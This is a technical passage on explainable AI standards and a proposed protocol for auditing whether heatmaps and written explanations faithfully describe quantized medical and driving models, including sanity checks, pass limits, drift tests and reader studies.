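NIST IR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), states the requirement most directly. A system should give a reason for its output, the user should be able to understand the reason, and the reason should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output.

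NIST separates explanation accuracy, which is essentially faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. The explanation has to reflect the system that produced the output, so for a quantized product, a heatmap of the full-precision original does not meet this principle unless there is evidence that both models rely on the same things.

But the report provides no score, required test or certification. It says that different users need different amounts of detail, and a short explanation for a patient will leave out much of what a developer needs. That makes a universal threshold difficult to set.

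IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the person receiving it. The standard sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for groups including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, for example, the system must be able to explain its most recent action on request.

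These numbers measure what kind of information a system provides, not how faithful that information is. A quantized driving model that answers "I slowed down for the pedestrian" has the feature that level 3 calls for. If the model actually slowed down because of the car's earlier motion, the answer would not meet the definition of transparency, but the standard has no numerical test to detect this.

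IEEE 2894, published in 2024, and ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, are mainly reference documents. IEEE 2894 is a guide to the structure, methods and evaluation of explainable AI. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches for different people at different stages of a system's life. Both documents can help a maker choose a method, but following them does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

The European standards for the AI Act could have more influence. They are voluntary, but a maker that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Most makers will therefore probably follow them. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Requiring makers in that standard to test explanations on the deployed model would influence them more than another set of principles.

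### Should the law require explanations at all?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against relying on explanations because current methods cannot assure a doctor that an individual decision is correct. A heatmap may mark part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. The doctor has to guess which, and may assume that the model used the same feature a doctor would.

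They recommend testing the model thoroughly, including at hospitals that did not supply its training data. They still see explanations as useful for finding faults and auditing systems. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should focus on safety and effectiveness instead of requiring explanations.

Doctors already accept some treatments without knowing how they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Trials had to show that it helped patients, and a plausible mechanism could not replace that evidence.

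The comparison has limits because every batch of aspirin has the same active ingredient, whereas a software maker can change a model overnight. A trial also gives an average result, but a doctor has to decide how to treat one patient. Amann and colleagues argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that leaving out explainability threatens central values in medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. Reddy also defends explainability in *Explainability and artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), a reply to Ghassemi and colleagues.

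In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) rejects both black-box models and explanations added afterwards, and recommends models that people can understand directly. This would solve much of the problem for a simple risk score with five visible inputs, because an engineer could read the rounded weights. The approach is harder to apply to images, where even the built-in map of Angelakis's classifier did poorly on faithfulness tests.

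The experiments so far mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts that explanations catch individual errors. Heatmaps did not stop clinicians from following a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and they were a poor guide to which findings were false in Chapagai and colleagues' tests. These results are a reason not to accept heatmaps as a substitute for clinical testing, but they don't justify banning heatmaps, since explanations helped experts in some experiments.

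Quantization also exposes a weakness in relying on testing alone. A trial of the full-precision model is no better evidence about an INT8 product than a heatmap of the full-precision model is. Even a trial of the INT8 model could fail to show that it depends on a marker used at every test hospital. A faithful explanation might reveal that dependence before the model is used at a hospital with different markers.

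Regulators therefore have the strongest case for requiring clinical or safety tests of every deployed model, and evidence of faithfulness whenever a maker offers an explanation as a reason to trust or overrule an output. The same rule could apply to a heatmap on a scanner and to a driving model's written reason in a safety case. Its main drawback is that a maker could avoid the extra work by removing the explanation, leaving users with less information.

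Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring makers to keep the deployed model available for examination, even if users never see a heatmap. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are a partial precedent. They let the Commission's AI Office order companies to explain certain AI systems and provide access to them when it checks whether those companies are following the law.

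## How should the explanations of a quantized model be audited?

An audit should establish whether the deployed model's explanations are good enough for the decisions people base on them. Researchers have published methods for most of the individual tests, but the order of the steps, the pass limits and the rules for repeating the audit are proposals.

| Step | What published work supports | What is a proposal |
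|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the decision | Stating the purpose of an explanation | Writing it as a testable claim |
| 2. Record the models | Checking the file and software; evidence that chips differ | Testing a substitute model against the deployed one |
| 3. Set pass limits | Letting limits depend on the use | Calculating them from the harm |
| 4. Measure repeat-run variation, then drift | The control itself | Applying it to each image |
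| 5. Randomize the weights | The test and its criticisms | Using it to choose a similarity measure |
| 6. Test faithfulness | Deletion and insertion tests | A pass rule for each image |
| 7. Compare with experts | Overlap scores and ratings | Doing this only after step 6 |
| 8. Separate flips and rare classes | Evidence that averages hide both | Minimum numbers of cases |
| 9. Test readers | Experiments at full precision | Using the quantized model's own failures |
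| 10. Decide, inform users, repeat | Warning users about limitations | The rest |

### What existing protocols and tools cover

Angelakis checked a deployed INT8 medical model more thoroughly than the other quantization studies did, confirming that each converted file contained the 16 expected integer multiplications and that the software performed them in integers. But the comparison began with a model that already simulated rounding, and it included no expert markings or clinicians.

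Quantus is an open-source toolkit for scoring explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of measures:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the parts marked as important affect the output |
| Robustness | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly |
| Localization | Whether the marks fall on a labelled object |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation concentrates on a few parts |
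| Randomization | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights become random |
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys mathematical rules, such as scores adding up to the output |

Researchers continue to extend Quantus. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), for example, added a way to judge an explanation's score by comparing it with the score of the reversed explanation. An auditor still has to decide what score is good enough and make sure the toolkit queries the deployed model.

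Combining everything into one score is risky. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, average a stability score and a fidelity score into a "Trust Score". They tried it on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. To measure fidelity, they replaced the $k$ most important features with average values and calculated, apart from a tiny constant,

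$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the original prediction and $f(x_{\setminus k})$ is the prediction without those features. They write that a score near 1 means the prediction clearly changed, but the formula gives the opposite. If the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the score is 0.1, and if it does not move at all, the score is 1.

The mistake changes which method ranks higher. In their neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 2%, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. Yet LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 to SHAP's 0.729. Reversing the fidelity score would put SHAP ahead, at about 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

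For clinical systems, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items to assess and report, including an explanation's purpose, correctness, consistency and limitations. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that the checklist still needs testing in clinics and that no validated instrument covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance.

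### State the claim and the decision

"The heatmap makes the model transparent" is too vague to test. The auditor should write a claim that a measurement could contradict, and name the decision that depends on it:

| Explanation | Testable claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on a chest X-ray | Covering the marked area lowers this model's pneumonia score more than covering other areas of the same size. | Whether a radiologist accepts the finding |
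| Heatmap from a crash replay | Covering the cyclist's wheels lowers the confidence of the detector that was in the car. | Whether an investigator attributes the crash to the detector |
| Written reason for choosing a drug | The model's answer depended on the symptoms that the reason mentions. | Whether a doctor follows the advice |

"The heatmap shows where the disease is" is a different claim, and testing it requires comparing the heatmap with experts' markings. A maker that advertises both claims about its X-ray heatmap should test both.

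### Record the deployed model and the model being explained

For the deployed model, the auditor should record a checksum of the file, the number of bits, the calibration data, the software versions, the processor and how the software prepares the image. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that shows whether the file has changed. Angelakis recorded the software versions and checksums, but the audit script did not record the exact processor model. The processor model can matter because Shin found that the same INT8 file gave different answers on different processors.

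The auditor should keep the same record for the model that the explainer queries. If that model is a floating-point substitute for the deployed one, the auditor can cover the same areas in a sample of images, run both models on them, and compare how far each model's score falls. If covering the left lung lowers the substitute's score by 0.40 but the deployed model's by only 0.05, the heatmap may explain the substitute well but not the deployed model.

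The audit record should also include the explainer's settings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which neutral input to compare with, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An auditor who used different methods or settings for two models could therefore mistake the resulting difference for a large effect of quantization.

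*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) shows how to avoid this when studying language models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into individual features. They changed only the language model's weights and kept the autoencoder, the text and the layer fixed.

### Set pass limits before seeing the results

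A developer who sets the limits after seeing the audit results can pick whichever measure the model passes. The limits should instead be based on the harm a misleading explanation could do.

Suppose a share $m$ of explanations is misleading, and a misleading explanation turns a right decision into a wrong one with probability $c$. Explanations then cause wrong decisions in a share $m \times c$ of cases. If the greatest acceptable share is $r$, the limit is

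$$m \le \frac{r}{c}$$

These invented figures show how the limit depends on the disease:

| | Common, minor finding | Rare, dangerous disease |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable wrong decisions caused by explanations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that a misleading heatmap causes a wrong decision | 5% | 10% |
| Limit on misleading heatmaps | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cases needed to show this if none fail | About 150 | About 1,500 |

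The maker, clinicians and patients' representatives would have to agree on the first row, which is an ethical judgement. The 4.9% loss of accuracy that Kayser and colleagues measured could be a starting value for the second row. The formula ignores any benefit of explanations, so a maker with good evidence that its heatmaps help clinicians catch errors could argue for a looser limit.

The last row is there because a test can find no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero. If 1% of heatmaps were misleading, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Finding no failures is therefore consistent with a true rate of about 1% if the test had 300 cases, and about 7% if it had 40.

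#### Why not require a correlation of 0.9?

There is no good basis for a general threshold for the correlation between the original and quantized heatmaps. In the study by Rabbi and colleagues, VGG19's 4-bit LIME maps would have passed a threshold of 0.8 and EfficientNet-B0's would have failed, although VGG19's maps lost more of their faithfulness score.

The same correlation can also have different consequences. A heatmap that spreads slightly within a large pneumonia might not affect anyone's decision, but an equally large numerical change could move the only bright spot from a small tumour to a rib. Brankovic and colleagues similarly let the threshold for their clinical ratings depend on the purpose.

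### Measure repeat-run variation before drift

For LIME and other methods with random steps, the auditor has to measure repeat-run variation before blaming quantization for a change. Patel's control for rounded input data would work for quantized models as follows:

1. Choose an image and a class, and run the explainer ten times on each model with different random seeds.
2. Calculate the average similarity between maps from the same model.
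3. Calculate the average similarity between maps from different models, and subtract it from the first average.
4. Shuffle the 20 maps into two random groups of ten, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times.
5. Count the image as drifted if the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

Here are invented correlations for two images:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
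| Between runs on the full-precision model | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Between runs on the quantized model | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Between the two models | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Difference | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The explanation for image A has probably drifted, even though its maps from the two models agree much better than image B's do. For image B, the explainer is too unstable to show whether anything has changed. Taking more samples might help. If it doesn't, the auditor should reject the method, since a clinician would see only one of these varying maps.

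"Almost all" needs to be defined as a specific percentage. If an image counts as drifted when its difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled differences, about 5% of images will qualify by chance, which is nearly 50 false alarms in a test of 970 images. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduces this to about one.

Ralinirina and colleagues tested something different by comparing the explanation of each input with explanations of slightly noisy copies. LIME's stability scores on their three original models ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, but these scores reflect both LIME's response to the noise and its own random variation.

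Grad-CAM normally gives the same map each time it is run on the same setup, so any difference between the models' maps, even one too small to see, exceeds the variation between repeat runs. For such methods, the auditor should define in advance which changes are large enough to matter, such as the brightest point moving to a different part of the anatomy.

### Check that the explainer responds to the model

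An explainer could show almost no drift because its output depends little on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a control for this, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. A second version retrains the model on shuffled labels.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed when the researchers randomized the weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, but the rank correlation of the signed scores had fallen to about zero.

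*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later showed that this control is a poor way to rank methods. Maps full of random noise do very well because two noisy maps have little in common, even if neither reflects the model. The original test also randomizes the last layers first, so the early layers still pick out the same edges and objects, and a faithful map may have good reason to stay partly the same. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat plain gradients on a faithfulness test that covered parts of the image.

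Whether an explanation method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation marked the correct object in these images and passed the check.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs, both available in Quantus. One averages the maps of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the noise before the comparison. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

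$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the randomized model, and $\xi$ is a map's complexity, measured by how widely its values spread over a histogram. If the complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A positive score means that the map has become more disordered, as it should when randomization has removed what the model learned. None of the ten explanation methods in the comparison was consistently best.

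The control can also show whether a similarity measure is any use. Angelakis compared maps before and after randomizing all of a model's weights:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.225 |

RISE's explanations seem not to depend on the model at all when compared by cosine similarity, but their top patches overlapped only as much as they would by chance. Auditors should not use cosine similarity to measure RISE's drift, because even a ruined model would score almost perfectly.

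Failing the control is therefore a reason to investigate or reject a method, but passing shows only that the method responds to the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both versions to object detectors, so the control also works for driving systems.

### Test faithfulness on the deployed model, then ask experts

The auditor should run the faithfulness test on the exact model file, software and processor in use. For each image, the auditor can run a deletion test three times, removing parts of the image in the order ranked by the quantized model's heatmap, in the order ranked by the original model's heatmap, and in random order.

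To test the heatmap for a single image, the auditor could cover the marked area and then, one at a time, 20 random areas of the same size, using realistic replacements. The heatmap passes if covering the marked area lowers the score more than covering at least 19 of the random areas does. When a disease affects both lungs, this rule can wrongly fail a heatmap that marks only one, because the model may still detect the disease from the other. An insertion test, which restores the marked area first, can show whether that area is enough for the finding.

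Written reasons need other tests, such as the biasing-features and CC-SHAP tests that Wang and colleagues used.

The auditor should compare the explanations with expert annotations, where these exist, only after the faithfulness test. If a heatmap passes that test but marks the wrong anatomy, the problem is in the model. The comparison should include a baseline that uses the same average map for every patient. Most of the methods that Arun and colleagues tested failed to beat this baseline.

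When nobody has marked the disease in the images, experts can rate the explanations. Brankovic and colleagues suggest rating relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, and using several experts because their reasoning can differ. They advise against adding the ratings together, since a heatmap can be coherent without helping anyone decide what to do.

### Look at flips and rare diseases separately

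Suppose an auditor compares a full-precision chest X-ray model with its INT8 version on 1,000 images. All the numbers in this example are invented. The prediction flips on 30 images. On the other 970, the auditor counts heatmaps that drift beyond repeat-run variation:

| Images with unchanged predictions | Number | Drifted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 970 | 58 | 6.0% | 4.7% to 7.7% |
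| Rare disease | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Everything else | 930 | 46 | 4.9% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

Drift is about six times as common for the rare disease. A reader who saw only the first row would miss this, because the overall figure of 6.0% looks reassuring and has a fairly narrow interval. The interval for the rare disease is wide because there are only 40 images, but even its lower end is far above the rate for everything else.

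The auditor can use drift to decide where to look, so the next step is to test the faithfulness of all 40 rare-disease heatmaps, including the unchanged ones, which could also be unfaithful. If 9 of the 12 drifted heatmaps fail, at least 9 of the 40 (22.5%) are misleading, compared with a limit of 0.2% for a rare, dangerous disease.

Even if all 40 had passed, the sample would have been too small to meet that limit. For a disease as rare as aortic calcification was in the pruning study by Khalid and colleagues, an auditor would need about 575,000 ordinary images to find 1,500 cases. Collecting rare cases deliberately from several hospitals is more practical, but the auditor should report them separately because mixing them in would distort the overall rate. If there are still too few cases of a disease, the maker can leave out heatmaps for it.

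The auditor should also analyze the 30 flips separately. If the full test set contained 50 rare-disease images and 10 of them flipped, the flip rate for those images would be 20%, compared with about 2% for the others. Measuring drift only where predictions match would miss those 10 patients. For each flip, the auditor should record which model was right and compute both models' heatmaps for both answers, so that each comparison is between heatmaps for the same class.

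### Test whether readers make better decisions

A reader test shows what people do with the explanations. It should use past cases with known outcomes, so that no patient is at risk, and assign the conditions at random:

| What the clinician sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The model's finding alone | Performance without an explanation |
| The finding with the deployed model's heatmap | Benefit or harm in normal use |
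| The finding with a heatmap moved to an implausible place | Whether clinicians notice an obvious fault or reject a correct finding |
| The finding with an unfaithful heatmap on plausible anatomy | Whether a convincing heatmap leads them to accept a wrong finding |

Each condition should include both correct and incorrect findings. The heatmaps that failed the faithfulness test would work well in the last condition, because they are mistakes the product actually makes. The organisers should tell participants beforehand that some explanations may be wrong, and show them which ones afterwards.

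*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* recommends comparing clinicians' accuracy, confidence and time with and without explanations, and checking whether they trust the model too much when it is wrong. Average trust alone is a poor measure of success, because more trust is harmful if it makes clinicians accept more wrong findings. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a review of ten studies, in which explanations increased clinicians' trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two.

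The test needs about 900 readings in each condition, for example 30 clinicians reading 30 cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 85% to 80%. In practice it needs more, because readings by the same person or of the same case tend to be similar.

To test accident investigators, organisers can use recorded driving scenes for which they already know what the car's detector reported and why. Some investigators would get a heatmap from the deployed detector and others would get one from the full-precision detector, without being told which detector produced it. The organisers would count how often each group blames the wrong component or draws a conclusion that the replay cannot support.

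### What should happen after a failure?

The right response depends on whether the model, the explanation or only the compression is at fault:

| What the audit finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The original model's explanations pass, but the quantized model's fail. | Repair the quantized model or use higher precision. |
| The model performs well, but no available method explains it faithfully. | Withdraw the explanation. |
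| A faithful explanation shows that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a marker on the film. | Withdraw the model. |
| Too many predictions have become wrong. | Withdraw the quantized model, even if its explanations pass. |

If a heatmap faithfully shows that a model relies on a marker, hiding the heatmap would be the worst response, because users would no longer be warned about a fault the model still has. Withdrawing an explanation can also change how well people use the model, so if the clinical trial included heatmaps, the maker needs evidence that clinicians still perform safely without them.

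In the invented example, the maker could try higher precision first. If the rare-disease heatmaps still fail, it could withdraw them and keep reporting the finding, provided the predictions for that disease are accurate enough. The maker should test any repaired model on new images, since it may have tuned the repair to the old ones.

#### What to tell users

Users need to know which model the explanation describes, what it can show and where it failed. A notice beside the heatmap could read: "The bright area had the most effect on this software's score. It may not be the site of disease, and it does not show that the finding is correct. We do not show heatmaps for aortic calcification because they were unreliable in tests." The instructions can give the failure rates, the number of cases and the software version. Brankovic and colleagues advise clinicians to use explanations only to supplement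 their own judgement.

### When is a new audit necessary?

The maker should keep a fixed set of reference images, including rare cases and images close to a decision boundary, and record the deployed model's outputs and explanations for them. After a small technical change, an engineer can run the set again. If any output or explanation differs, the maker should repeat the affected tests. Otherwise, a full audit is probably unnecessary.

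| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New weights, number of bits, rounding method or calibration data | Full audit |
| New processor, driver or software version | Reference images first, then the affected tests if anything differs |
| New explanation method or settings | Repeat every test of the explanations |
| New colours or brightness cut-off in the display | New reader test |
| New scanner, camera, hospital or group of patients | Full audit on new images |
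| New decision based on the explanation | New claim, pass limits and reader test |
| An accident, a complaint or a rise in overruled findings | Investigate, then repeat the affected tests |

The reference images cannot reveal a problem with a new scanner or a new group of patients, because the model's outputs on those images would stay the same. Images from the new scanner or patients might contain values outside the calibrated range or show a disease that the first audit barely covered.
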